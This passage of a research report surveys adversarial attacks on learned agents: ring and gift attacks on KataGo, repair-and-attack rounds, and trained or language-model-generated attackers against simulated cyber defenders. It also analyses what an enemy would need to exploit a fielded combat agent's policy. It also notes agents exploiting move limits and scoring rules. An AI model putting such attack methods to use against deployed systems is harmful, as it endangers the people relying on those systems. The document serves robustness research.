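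The researchers conclude that a transformer slightly deeper than the program's 16 layers would not help. If the program failed because it was too shallow to take in a large ring, it should do better on small boards, where there is less to take in. But it still lost to the retrained adversary on 13×13 boards, and it misjudged a ring that the researchers built by hand on an 11×11 board, even with 512 visits. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would help.

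The experiment shows that convolutions are not necessary for the weakness, since a strong program without them has it too. The shortcut could still be the cause, because a transformer can also learn to add up contributions along connected stones. If that rule is right in nearly every training position, training rewards it in a transformer as much as in a convolutional network.

### Rare rings and identical opponents

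The transformer program was trained by self-play, as KataGo was, and Tseng and colleagues name this as the likely remaining cause. In self-play both sides misjudge rings in the same way. A player whose network rates its opponent's ring as safe has no reason to spend a hundred moves surrounding it, so games that would expose the mistake are rare. The simulated robots of 2019 probably shared blind spots with their training partners too.

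Wu puts more weight on how rare these positions are. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason appear in fewer than one natural game in a thousand. KataGo could still have seen some in training. The 2022 network had trained on 56.6 million games, and at a rate of one in a thousand, about 57,000 of them would have contained such a ring. On this account, the training games included rings, but judging them correctly brought very little benefit when averaged over all of the network's training.

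The two accounts are compatible, and the experiments so far cannot separate them. Large rings at risk are also rare in professional games, so a program that learned only from human games would see few of them too. If that program misjudged rings, this would suggest that rarity was the cause, since the program had never played against itself. Tseng and colleagues trained their own programs only by self-play, and they leave open the possibility that the fault lies in deep learning more generally. Self-play is therefore the main suspected cause by elimination, but it has not been tested directly. A developer can more easily test whether rarity matters by adding rings to the training games, as Wu began to do with KataGo in December 2022.

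## 2022 to 2026: attempts to repair KataGo

After Wu began adding rings to the training games, KataGo's networks learned to beat the adversary that had beaten them. Researchers then trained new adversaries against the repaired networks. Nearly all of these won by capturing a ring again, but one found a weakness unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, ran most of these tests. They also tried their own, more systematic repair.

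### What a repair has to achieve

Every Go program loses some games, so a loss alone does not show that a repair has failed. Tseng and colleagues use three definitions of robustness.

One definition of robustness compares the program with people. A program is human-robust if no opponent can make it lose through blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. In the hypothetical test, an all-knowing observer picks a few moments at which a human takes over from the program. If the human would then reliably win a game that the program loses, the program is not human-robust. The human must find the good moves on purpose, because some beginners can avoid the attack by accident. They rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but can remove stones that the adversary needs later. They would lose this protection as they improved.

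The second definition is the cost of training an attacker. Unlike exploitability, it takes account of how hard a flaw is to find. Tseng and colleagues ask for the cheapest training that produces a winning adversary:

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{T} \left\{ C(T) \;:\; \pi_T \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a fraction } 1-p \text{ of games} \right\}$$

Here *T* is a way of training an adversary, *C(T)* is the computation it takes, and *π_T* is the resulting adversary, which may not use more computation per move than the victim *π*. With *p* at 10%, the measure is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins 90% of its games. Nobody can try every way of training, so experiments can only give an upper bound on this amount. With *p* at 50%, the computation used to train the victim is always an upper bound, because a program wins half its games against itself. The definition assumes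 that the attacker cannot read the victim's weights. An attacker who had them could copy the victim without any training, and KataGo's weights are public.

The third definition is how well the program recovers when it searches more. The researchers compare how fast its win rate rises, as its own visits increase, against an adversary and against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. If the program needs more extra search to overcome the adversary than the copy, it is poor at correcting its mistakes.

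### Ring positions in self-play

KataGo's usual training already starts about 14% of self-play games from prepared positions that rarely arise naturally, such as a complicated corner sequence. Wu added positions modelled on the adversary's games, and at first 0.08% of self-play games started from them. Online players kept finding other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and as Wu added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

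Wu had estimated that rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. If every added game contained a ring, even the initial 0.08% increased KataGo's exposure to them by at least 80%.

The old adversary soon stopped working. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games, whereas the 2022 network had lost every game under the same conditions. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

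Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on the network of December 2023, which had received more than twice as much training on rings. They trained the adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days, mostly against successive KataGo networks. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The stones it placed inside the ring formed almost the same shape every time. The researchers suspected that the repair had left fewer ways to attack, so the adversary had to specialise.

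In February 2024 Wu added positions from this adversary's games as well. By May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. This repair took effect faster than the first, which had needed several hundred million training steps.

Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its rings are oblong and larger than the original ones. The researchers stopped while its win rate was still rising, because games against a victim that searches heavily take a lot of compute to generate. It also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the previous, specialised adversary, which therefore had not found the best attack available. Pelrine copied the new attack by hand and beat the December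 2023 network with it.

These results support Wu's view that rarity matters, since the network learned to judge the rings it practised on but did not learn the kind of general rule a human player would. In every ring attack, an amateur could save the game by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring is captured. Those stones have few liberties and cannot be defended.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the research group's plain-language account of its work, KataGo's developer gives a reason why examples do not go far enough. Rings differ in size, in whether they contain an eye and how big it is, in how firmly their stones connect, and in whether the group inside is alive. The ring may be racing an outside group for liberties, and there may be a ko or even a second ring within the first. Even the features with only two or three possible values allow several hundred combinations.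 Ordinary fights in Go are just as varied, but self-play explores them constantly. He argues that an adversary needs only one or two combinations that the network gets wrong. It then has little reason to look for others, so its games reveal only a small part of the problem.

Wu made a similar point in an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, published a year or two after the attacks became known. He said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on rings in general. He also described a second shortcut that fails on rings. Players usually call an eye false, and therefore worthless, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, two such eyes can keep the group alive. Wu said people find this odd at first but usually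 understand it quickly once it is explained.

### The gift attack

For one attack on the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build rings, hoping it would explore more widely. It found a new strategy and won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 visits. KataGo is already stronger than any human at about 64 visits.

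The attack works because of the superko rule, which prevents endless loops by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Suppose KataGo has a white stone at A and adds another beside it at B, leaving the two stones with one liberty, at C. The adversary plays at C and captures both. Normally KataGo could retake the capturing stone by playing at A again. But that would leave a stone at A and nothing at B or C, as before KataGo played at B, so the rule forbids it. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses its next turn to secure the spot. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that this revives an entire group that had been dead.

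KataGo gains nothing by giving up the two stones, since the exchange would not help it even if it could retake the stone. A person could avoid the loss by not adding the second stone. KataGo trained under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids at that moment. That input does not mark a move that will only become illegal two turns later, so the network would have to work out the sequence itself.

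KataGo's developer examined the network's raw output and found that its predictions for these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. Some rule sets forbid a repeated position only if the same player is also to move. Under those rules White could retake the stone at A, so the network should evaluate the position differently. He points out that the choice of superko rule doesn't matter in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes also come up fairly often in real games, but through a different order of moves that makes them harmless. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is safe and extended this to the one order of moves where it is not.

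The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it much more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. The gift adversary's win rate falls steeply once KataGo uses more than 512 visits. After the February 2024 update, which also added positions from the adversary's games, the adversary lost all 200 test games against KataGo at 512 visits. KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudge these positions. The adversary won few games against those networks, probably because it had specialised in steering the December 2023 network into the positions.

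The adversary also exploited the move limit used in training. To save time, Tseng and colleagues ended training games after 900 moves and scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to drag games out with long ko fights, and the share reaching the limit rose to 59%. Stopping there could give it a win in a game it would have lost by playing on. Scoring games that reached the limit as losses for the adversary reduced the share to 22%, and penalizing them more than the heaviest normal defeat reduced it to zero.

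### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had waited for somebody to find an attack before training against it. Tseng and colleagues combined both steps in one procedure, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original ring adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it again.

Gleave and colleagues had proposed this cycle after their work on the robots. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the other 82% against itself, so that it would not forget ordinary Go as the robot runner had forgotten its normal opponents. It also kept training on games from all the previous rounds. The settings caused this by accident, but it probably helped KataGo remember those rounds.

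In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and with 16 or more visits it usually beat all the earlier ones too. But it seldom won every game, even though the adversaries played terribly by normal standards, and it remained weak with very little search. The nine defences took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

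All nine adversaries attacked rings, but in different ways. The second put a very large group inside the ring. The fourth, fifth and sixth took territory first, then let KataGo push in and cut off a group at the edge, which closed the ring. The seventh and eighth set up ko fights inside. The ninth tended to use a small diamond of stones. Tseng and colleagues think a human who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all.

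The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training used 26% as much compute as KataGo's, including the compute for the adversaries KataGo trained against. Excluding those adversaries, the figure is about a third.

That adversary descended from the eight before it, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two from other starting points, without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. One began from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings, but it still ended up attacking them. It leads KataGo to build a ring that includes several bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones separated by a gap of two points, and it is normally reliable because if the opponent plays on one point, the other side can connect through the other. The adversary leaves many of its own stones open to capture,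 surrounds the ring, and threatens to cut a joint. KataGo connects the joint, which fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the ring. KataGo could have captured one of the exposed stones instead.

This adversary, trained with 5% of the compute used to train KataGo, won 81% of games when its victim used 512 visits, but only 4% when the victim used 4,096. The other fresh adversary, which opens the game by passing several times, won 91% and 5% respectively. Both adversaries used 600 visits against the victim's 512, but this does not explain their wins, because these two and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of their games when they used only 64 visits.

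The repair also made KataGo slightly worse at ordinary Go. The original network won 66% of games against the final one when both used 4,096 visits. The final network is still far stronger than any human.

### Do attackers keep the advantage?

The table lists the results of the attacks and the computation used to train each adversary, as a percentage of the computation used to train its victim. The adversary's total includes the training of any earlier adversaries it was developed from. The first row gives 10% instead of the original paper's 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took more computation than that paper assumed.

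| KataGo network | Adversary | Cost | Win rate, by KataGo's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no repair | Original ring attack | 10% | 97% at 4,096 |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Larger rings | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
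| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Fresh, bamboo joints | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | Fresh, opens by passing | 9% | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers. Every repaired network lost to some adversary trained with much less compute than the network itself. None is human-robust, since an amateur could defend against all these attacks almost every time. The strongest adversaries also win on the third test, because KataGo needs more extra search to beat them than to beat itself. An attacker can also start from an old adversary that others have trained. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network did this and needed only 293 GPU-days of further training, 0.7% of the compute used to train that network.

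The same researchers also take seriously the more hopeful possibility that KataGo would run out of weaknesses if it trained against enough different attacks. At 4,096 visits, no adversary has won more than 75% of games against a repaired network, compared with 97% before the repairs, and the two fresh adversaries won almost no games. Defending against a known attack also takes little compute, between 8 and 85 GPU-days per round.

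The nine-round experiment cannot settle this because its attacks were not very different from one another. Each adversary was developed from the previous one. The runs in rounds five, six and eight stalled or stopped early, so KataGo then trained against weak opponents. Small boards provide some evidence that wider coverage could work. No adversary succeeded with a ring or gift attack on boards smaller than 11×11. Wu believes that KataGo has found most of the best opening lines on an 8×8 board, and there may be too few positions left for an attacker to exploit. A 19×19 board has vastly more positions, and Wu's list of ring features suggests how quickly their number grows.

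The fresh adversaries' failures at high visits are weaker evidence than they seem. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. One of the fresh adversaries might have done the same with more training, and the ninth adversary's results show that there was a strategy to find. For now, the evidence supports the first reading at the budgets researchers have tried, but we can infer little from it about how KataGo would do after training on hundreds of unrelated attacks.

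In practice, an attack's success depends a lot on whether the attacker or the defender adapted last. Within a few months of an attack's publication, Wu can give users a network that beats it, but he cannot train against an attack that its owner keeps secret.

### Other ways to train

All these repairs add something to self-play. Another option would be to change how the program is matched with opponents during training. Tseng and colleagues suggest several methods that might find and remove weaknesses such as the ring during training, but they did not test any on Go.

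One family of methods trains a population of different agents. DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II program, for example, learned partly from opponents whose only task was to find flaws in it. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a more exact version of this idea. It keeps a pool of policies, computes their equilibrium mixture, trains a best response to that mixture, and adds the response to the pool.

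Rock-paper-scissors shows why this can help. Suppose the pool contains only "always rock". The best response, "always paper", joins the pool. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium mixture is pure paper, and the best response to that is "always scissors". Naive self-play would now return to rock and keep cycling. PSRO keeps all three policies in its pool, and their equilibrium mixture plays each a third of the time. No response beats that mixture, so the process stops with an exploitability of zero.

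In Go, the hard part would be training the best responses. Each one took hundreds of GPU-days in the nine rounds, and a response can still miss the flaw. When researchers started an adversary from a copy of the strong 2022 network, its win rate against that network stayed flat for 50 million training steps. A version of PSRO that builds each new policy from the current best one might fail in the same way and never add a ring attack to its pool. It would probably have to start some responses from weak or random networks, which would take more compute.

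DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, does not use a pool. It learns by self-play with a modified reward, which is designed to move the players towards an equilibrium instead of letting them cycle through strategies. Tseng and colleagues point out that Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times larger than that of Go, so the method can handle large games. But the size of the game doesn't show how close the result is to a true equilibrium. To find out, an attacker would have to look for weaknesses, as attackers did with KataGo.

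The researchers also suggest reducing the computation needed to find attacks, so that the victim can train against more of them, and letting the victim keep learning while an attacker probes it. The second idea would remove the frozen opponent that all these attacks rely on.

Changing the network's design has helped somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a Go network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that this design significantly lowered the ring attack's average success rate from 70.44%. According to Tseng and colleagues, the mixed network still misjudges some ring positions.

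### KataGo in 2026

According to KataGo's training website, volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games by July 2026, compared with 56.6 million for the network that lost in 2022. In May 2024 the project released the first network in a larger series, known as b28. In April 2026 it began generating self-play games with a still larger network, b40c768, which had the highest reliable rating in July.

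KataGo's design changed again a few weeks later. In *Transformers are here*, a note from the summer of 2026, AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo has released networks based on transformers. It says they make its analysis much stronger at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The company has an interest in saying so, and does not mention rings.

A limited search found no published test of ring attacks on any of these networks. Tseng and colleagues left out the then-new b28 series because they would have had to adapt their attack software to it. KataGo's ratings are no substitute for such a test, because they come from matches between KataGo networks, which may inflate them slightly, according to the website. Shin Jin-seo's two wins in July 2026 did not test ring attacks either, since he won with ordinary play and a handicap.

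The newer networks may well be harder to attack. One of the b28 networks released in 2026 trained mostly on KataGo's public games, which presumably include the ones that start from ring positions. The transformer program that lost in 2024 was not trained on such games, so its defeat is a poor guide to how KataGo's transformers would do. But the network of May 2024 was trained on them, and it still lost more than half its games to an adversary that took little compute to retrain. Whether the new networks would do better is unknown, but a few hundred GPU-days and some programming would be enough to find out.

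## Learned agents in air combat and cyber defence, 2020 to 2026

KataGo and the simulated robots were learned policies that responded to an opponent and stayed fixed while an attacker trained against them. KataGo's closest military counterparts are agents that learn to fly dogfights or defend computer networks. Much other military software is less similar, because a program that picks out vehicles in camera images does not play against an opponent, and many autopilots follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Some dogfighting agents have beaten human pilots in simulation, and researchers have trained attackers against several of the network defenders.

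### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2020 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters one against one. The trials led up to Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme intended to build trust in autonomous air combat. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator and the agents that competitors practised against, according to its account, *AlphaDogfight Trials*. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest from the perspective of Lockheed Martin, whose agent, PHANG-MAN, finished second.

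The simulator modelled the F-16's flight in detail. An agent set the aircraft's ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle fifty times per simulated second. It always received its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, whereas a pilot has to keep the other aircraft in sight and estimate what it is doing.

The agents did not fire bullets. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone, 2 degrees wide, in front of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

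$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

which is 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

PHANG-MAN lost the final to an agent from Heron Systems, but it won all five of its fights against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. Heron's agent also beat its human opponent 5–0. Pope and colleagues say that PHANG-MAN took aggressive shots from head on and from the side, and took advantage of its human opponent's mistakes.

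Pilots train to avoid head-on gun passes because the aircraft may collide, and critics objected that the agents had won with a move no sensible pilot would make. The rules explain why the agents used it. The damage formula ignores which way the target is facing, and the rules that Pope and colleagues list include no penalty for a collision. When two aircraft fly straight at each other, each has the other in its cone, and the one with the better aim wins. If both fly at about 400 knots, they cover the distance from 3,000 to 500 feet in less than two seconds. An agent can correct its aim about 90 times in that time, far more often than a person can.

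The critics therefore had a point about the simulator. The pass attack on KataGo also relied on a scoring convention that people do not use in ordinary play. But the dogfighting agents were not adversarial policies, because nobody had trained them against these pilots and they used head-on shots against other opponents too.

### How the runner-up learned

PHANG-MAN consisted of four networks, three of which could each fly the aircraft alone. One manoeuvred to get behind the opponent and stay there, another took close shots that did the most damage, and the third tended to hold a position from which it could keep scoring. The fourth network chose among them ten times per second. Pope and colleagues trained the three flying networks for up to a month, froze them, and then trained the fourth for up to a week.

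The networks made every decision in flight, but people wrote the rewards used to train them, with advice from fighter pilots. The simulator rewarded only damage, which an untrained network would almost never inflict, so the team added rewards for goals such as pointing at the opponent. The two shooting networks earned these rewards from any direction and learned to attack from all sides, including head on. The network that tried to get behind its opponent also lost points for coming too close, but only when approaching from behind.

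PHANG-MAN met more varied opponents in training than KataGo did. It began with easy scripted ones. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added earlier versions of PHANG-MAN, the three flying networks on their own, and imitations of other teams' agents. It played against itself and thirty other opponents, and it met the difficult ones more often. Gleave had suggested that such a varied population would probably leave fewer blind spots.

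The tests of the finished agent reveal less about its blind spots, because none of the opponents had trained specifically to beat it. Pope and colleagues chose the version to enter by its results against three of their own agents. In 100 fights against each, the chosen version won 64, 62 and 65 and lost 15, 26 and 16. Two of the three were flying networks from its own team, and PHANG-MAN's training had included such opponents. Results also depended on the pairing. The cautious shooter did better against aggressive opponents than defensive ones, while the aggressive shooter did slightly better against defensive ones.

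The team also discovered by accident that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different models of graphics processor. Over a fight with 50 decisions per second, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two. The differences came from rounding rather than from an opponent looking for weaknesses, but they show how small a disturbance could decide a fight.

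### From simulation to aircraft and weapons

Air Combat Evolution ended with flights of full-size aircraft, using the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software could fly it while safety pilots on board could take back control. In 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) describes two ways a learned agent can control an aircraft. The network can set the controls directly, as PHANG-MAN's flying networks did, or it can choose a manoeuvre for a lower layer of software, either learned or hand-written, to carry out. Some designs also put hand-written limits around a learned policy. Greco's *ACE*, a master's thesis from Milan, describes a simulator with filters that smooth the policy's commands and keep the aircraft within its limits.

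Greco found that agents learned reliably in simplified games when he designed the rewards carefully. With realistic flight physics, they became more sensitive to starting conditions and details of the reward. Varied scenarios, limited information and opponents that fought back made the problem worse. Pierron and Lahire list transfer to real aircraft and robustness in unequal fights among the field's open problems.

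The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme aims to deploy more than a thousand autonomous drones alongside crewed fighters. Pierron and Lahire describe the drones' cooperative decision-making as closely related to multi-agent reinforcement learning. Their comparison is of principles and does not show that a learned policy will choose the drones' manoeuvres or targets.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any weapon in service chooses its engagements with a policy learned in this way, because armed forces seldom publish how their software makes decisions. Pope and colleagues wrote that the autonomous flight software then in use, such as autopilots and terrain avoidance, followed only fixed rules, which they attributed to a lack of trust in AI. Their article identifies no weapon with a learned policy, but they finished it by 2022, before the X-62A's dogfights, so it is weak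 evidence about 2026.

### The nearest test in air combat

A limited search found no published experiment in which an attacker was trained against a fixed, learned air-combat agent, including the agents on the X-62A and any system in service. Militaries may have run such tests without publishing them.

In the closest published case, the learned agent was the attacker rather than the victim. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) describes an agent for drone dogfights that trained against an opponent with hand-written rules. One rule kept the opponent from flying too low, and according to the paper, the agent learned to exploit this rule to defeat it. The adversaries in Go similarly exploited a weakness in KataGo, but they were trained to do so, whereas the dogfighting agent's developers only wanted it to fight well.

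The researchers then tested the agent from 400 random starting positions against eight versions of the opponent, each using a different combination of three tactics. The agent came out ahead against all eight, but did much worse against some than others. The altitude rule affected its results most, while a manoeuvre called the yo-yo made little difference because the opponent rarely used it at the short distances of these fights. Part of the agent's strength came from one habit of the opponent it had practised against. It is unknown how the agent would do against an opponent trained to beat it, since the eight versions differed only in which preset tactics they used.

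### A trained attacker against a network defender

Cyber defence researchers test learned agents on simulated computer networks, where a "blue" agent defends and a "red" agent attacks. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes one such contest, CAGE Challenge 2. The paper reports that the best learned defenders had a hierarchical design, and that a defender's strategy varied with the attacker's. A defender trained only against a few scripted attackers might therefore learn strategies that work only against those attackers.

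Melanie Meijer tested this on the same simulated network of 13 machines in a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *The Art of Digital Deception* (2024). The attacker starts with control of one user's computer, as if after a successful phishing email, and has to find and take over other machines until it can shut down an important server. The defender can inspect machines, set up decoy services, remove intruders, or restore a machine to a clean state, which takes it out of use for a while.

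Meijer first trained a defender for 4 million time steps with PPO, the algorithm used in the robot experiments, against the contest's two scripted attackers. One is given the network's layout and heads straight for the server, while the other explores each part of the network first. She then froze the defender and trained a new attacker against it, with black-box access and only the actions available to the scripted attackers. Meijer argues that this setup is realistic because a customer might buy a finished defender and install it unchanged.

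An attacker that started from scratch made little progress, because the defender blocked it before it had learned which actions were possible. Meijer therefore trained it for 600,000 steps against a defender that only watched, then for 2 million against the real one. She also had to change the reward, because zero-sum training did not lead to an effective attack. In some trials, the attacker collected points by repeatedly seizing the same machine as the defender restored it, and never reached the server. She gave the attacker 25 points for shutting down the server and smaller rewards for steps towards it.

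The table shows the defender's results over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps for each attacker. A score of zero is perfect for the defender.

| Attacker | Defender's average score | Episodes in which the attacker took control of the server | Episodes in which the server was never shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Scripted, explores | −27.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Scripted, direct | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
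| Trained | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

The trained attacker almost always gained control of the server, and the defender mostly saved it by restoring it at the last moment. When episodes lasted 150 steps instead of 100, the defender's success rate fell to 49.4%.

Some of the attacker's tricks exploited the defender's habits. To keep its hold on a valuable machine, it sometimes escalated its privileges on a less important one that it had attacked earlier. The defender tended to deal with the less important machine, which gave the attacker another step to advance from the valuable one. The trained attacker also learned to start from any of several machines, whereas the scripted attackers always reached the server by the same route.

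It is unclear how much each of these contributed. In Go, an amateur could beat the adversary that beat KataGo, so the adversary was not a strong player. Meijer did not run a comparable test, such as playing her attacker against a different defender, so it may simply have been a better attacker than the two scripts. Training it took 65% as many time steps as training the defender, compared with less than 3% for the robot adversaries. Meijer estimated that her defender would have placed around twelfth in the original contest, and she left attacks on the winning entries to future work.

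### Attack programs from a language model

In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), a group from three American universities, attacked several leading defenders in two simulators. In CAGE Challenge 4, several agents jointly defend a military network. CyberWheel bases its attacks on a catalogue of real hacking techniques. The group tried two kinds of attacker against each frozen defender. The first was a PPO agent that chose one action at a time, much as in the earlier robot experiments.

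The second used three language models. One summarises the logs of earlier attacks, the next writes a plan, and the last turns the plan into a Python program that conducts the whole attack. Only the planner learns. For each summary, it writes eight plans, and the simulator runs the resulting programs against the defender. Each program earns a reward *r* for events such as gaining control of a machine and loses points for failed attempts. The training algorithm then compares each plan with the rest of its group:

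$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

If the eight rewards average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, a plan with a reward of 16 gets a value of 1.5, and one with a reward of 8 gets −0.5. Training makes plans with positive values more likely and plans with negative values less likely. The planner is a small open model with 7 billion parameters, and Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate version for each defender.

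The models saw only what an attacker in the network could observe and were forbidden to look up hidden facts, such as which machines were decoys, but the prompts explained what each attack action required and achieved. The attackers also needed to run the defender many times, which is easy in a simulator but hard in someone else's network.

The table shows the defenders' average scores. Higher is better for the defender, and the CAGE 4 scores are totals of penalties.

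| Defender | Scripted attacker | PPO attacker | Language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4, graph network | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| CAGE 4, hierarchical (HMARL3) | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| CAGE 4, hierarchical (HMARL4) | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| CAGE 4, independently trained agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| CyberWheel | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

Masukawa and colleagues report that the language-model attacker made the CAGE 4 defenders' results 628% worse on average, increasing their penalties to about seven times their previous size. This figure averages the defenders' percentage changes, which depend heavily on how well each one did against the script. HMARL4, which had already done badly, got only 138% worse but still ended up with the lowest score of all.

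The PPO attacker did slightly more damage than the language models on CyberWheel, but HMARL4 lost far fewer points to it than to the script. Someone who tried only the PPO attacker might have concluded that HMARL4 was hard to exploit. Timbers and colleagues' first attack on their Go programs was misleading in the same way, since a better-trained version later won most of its games.

Even without training, the same small planner made the CAGE 4 defenders' scores 183% worse on average, so the scripted attackers had evidently been easy to improve on. Some of the tactics the trained planner learned would probably help against most defenders. In CAGE 4 it gave priority to machines that it already partly controlled, while the script treated all machines alike. In CyberWheel it gave up on a machine after several failures, because the machine might be a decoy. Masukawa and colleagues conclude that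 tests against scripted attackers greatly underestimate how brittle the defenders are, and their results support that. The results give less support to the idea that the defenders have peculiar blind spots like KataGo's, because the group did not test whether its attackers do badly against other opponents.

### Training defenders against learning attackers

Researchers have started to use such attackers in training. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) train attackers and defenders in turn, each as a best response to the other side. Their method resembles the PSRO method that Tseng and colleagues suggested for Go.

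*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) starts with a defender trained against the scripted attackers of CAGE Challenge 2, then gives the attacker new actions. An attacker learns to use these actions, and the defender trains further against it. Meijer's attacker succeeded without new actions, so a defender also needs to practise against new uses of existing ones.

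The attacks by Meijer and by Masukawa and colleagues all ran in simulators. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) reported that autonomous cyber agents were "still not used in practice", so at that time there would have been no learned defender in service for an outsider to attack.

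## Would a fielded combat agent be open to the same attack?

With no known test on a weapon in service, the claim that such an attack would work there is an inference from games and simulators. It applies only to weapons with a learned policy that responds to an opponent, and outsiders can seldom tell which weapons have one. For a weapon that does, the inference needs five premises:

1. The policy stays the same for long enough that an enemy can prepare against it.
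2. The enemy can practise against the policy or against something close to it.
3. The behaviour that triggers the weakness is physically possible, at a price the enemy will pay.
4. The weakness exists on the real weapon and not only in a simulator.
5. The failure costs the weapon's owner something important.

All five premises held easily for KataGo. Anyone can download it, a stone can go on almost any empty point, it trains on the same game it plays in matches, and losing one large group usually means losing the match. A weapon is harder to attack, but how much harder varies by premise.

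### How long a policy stays the same

Gleave and colleagues point out that developers normally freeze a safety-critical policy once they have tested it, and US military rules encourage this. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any change requires further testing to confirm that its critical safety features still work. If the algorithms change enough, senior officials must approve the weapon again.

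The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. An enemy therefore has to finish training an attack before the next update. In Go, training one attack on a repaired KataGo took 293 GPU-days, or about three days on a hundred GPUs if the work divided evenly. Each repair in the nine-round experiment took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, less than a day on the same hardware. A weapon's developer would then have to test the repaired policy and install it on every copy, so testing would probably delay an update more than training would.

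A weapon that kept learning in the field would be harder to exploit, but the enemy would then supply some of its training data, which could make it worse against other opponents. The robot runner that practised only against its adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. The policy in use would also no longer be exactly the one that testers had approved.

### Access to a copy

Weapon makers do not sell copies to their customers' enemies, so finding something to practise against is probably the attacker's hardest problem.

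In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the pass attack took about 92,000 games of practice and the ring attack about a million. If learning to beat a combat agent took 92,000 engagements of five minutes each, they would last 319 days end to end. Nobody could collect that much practice by fighting, so an attacker needs either the agent's software or the hardware that runs it.

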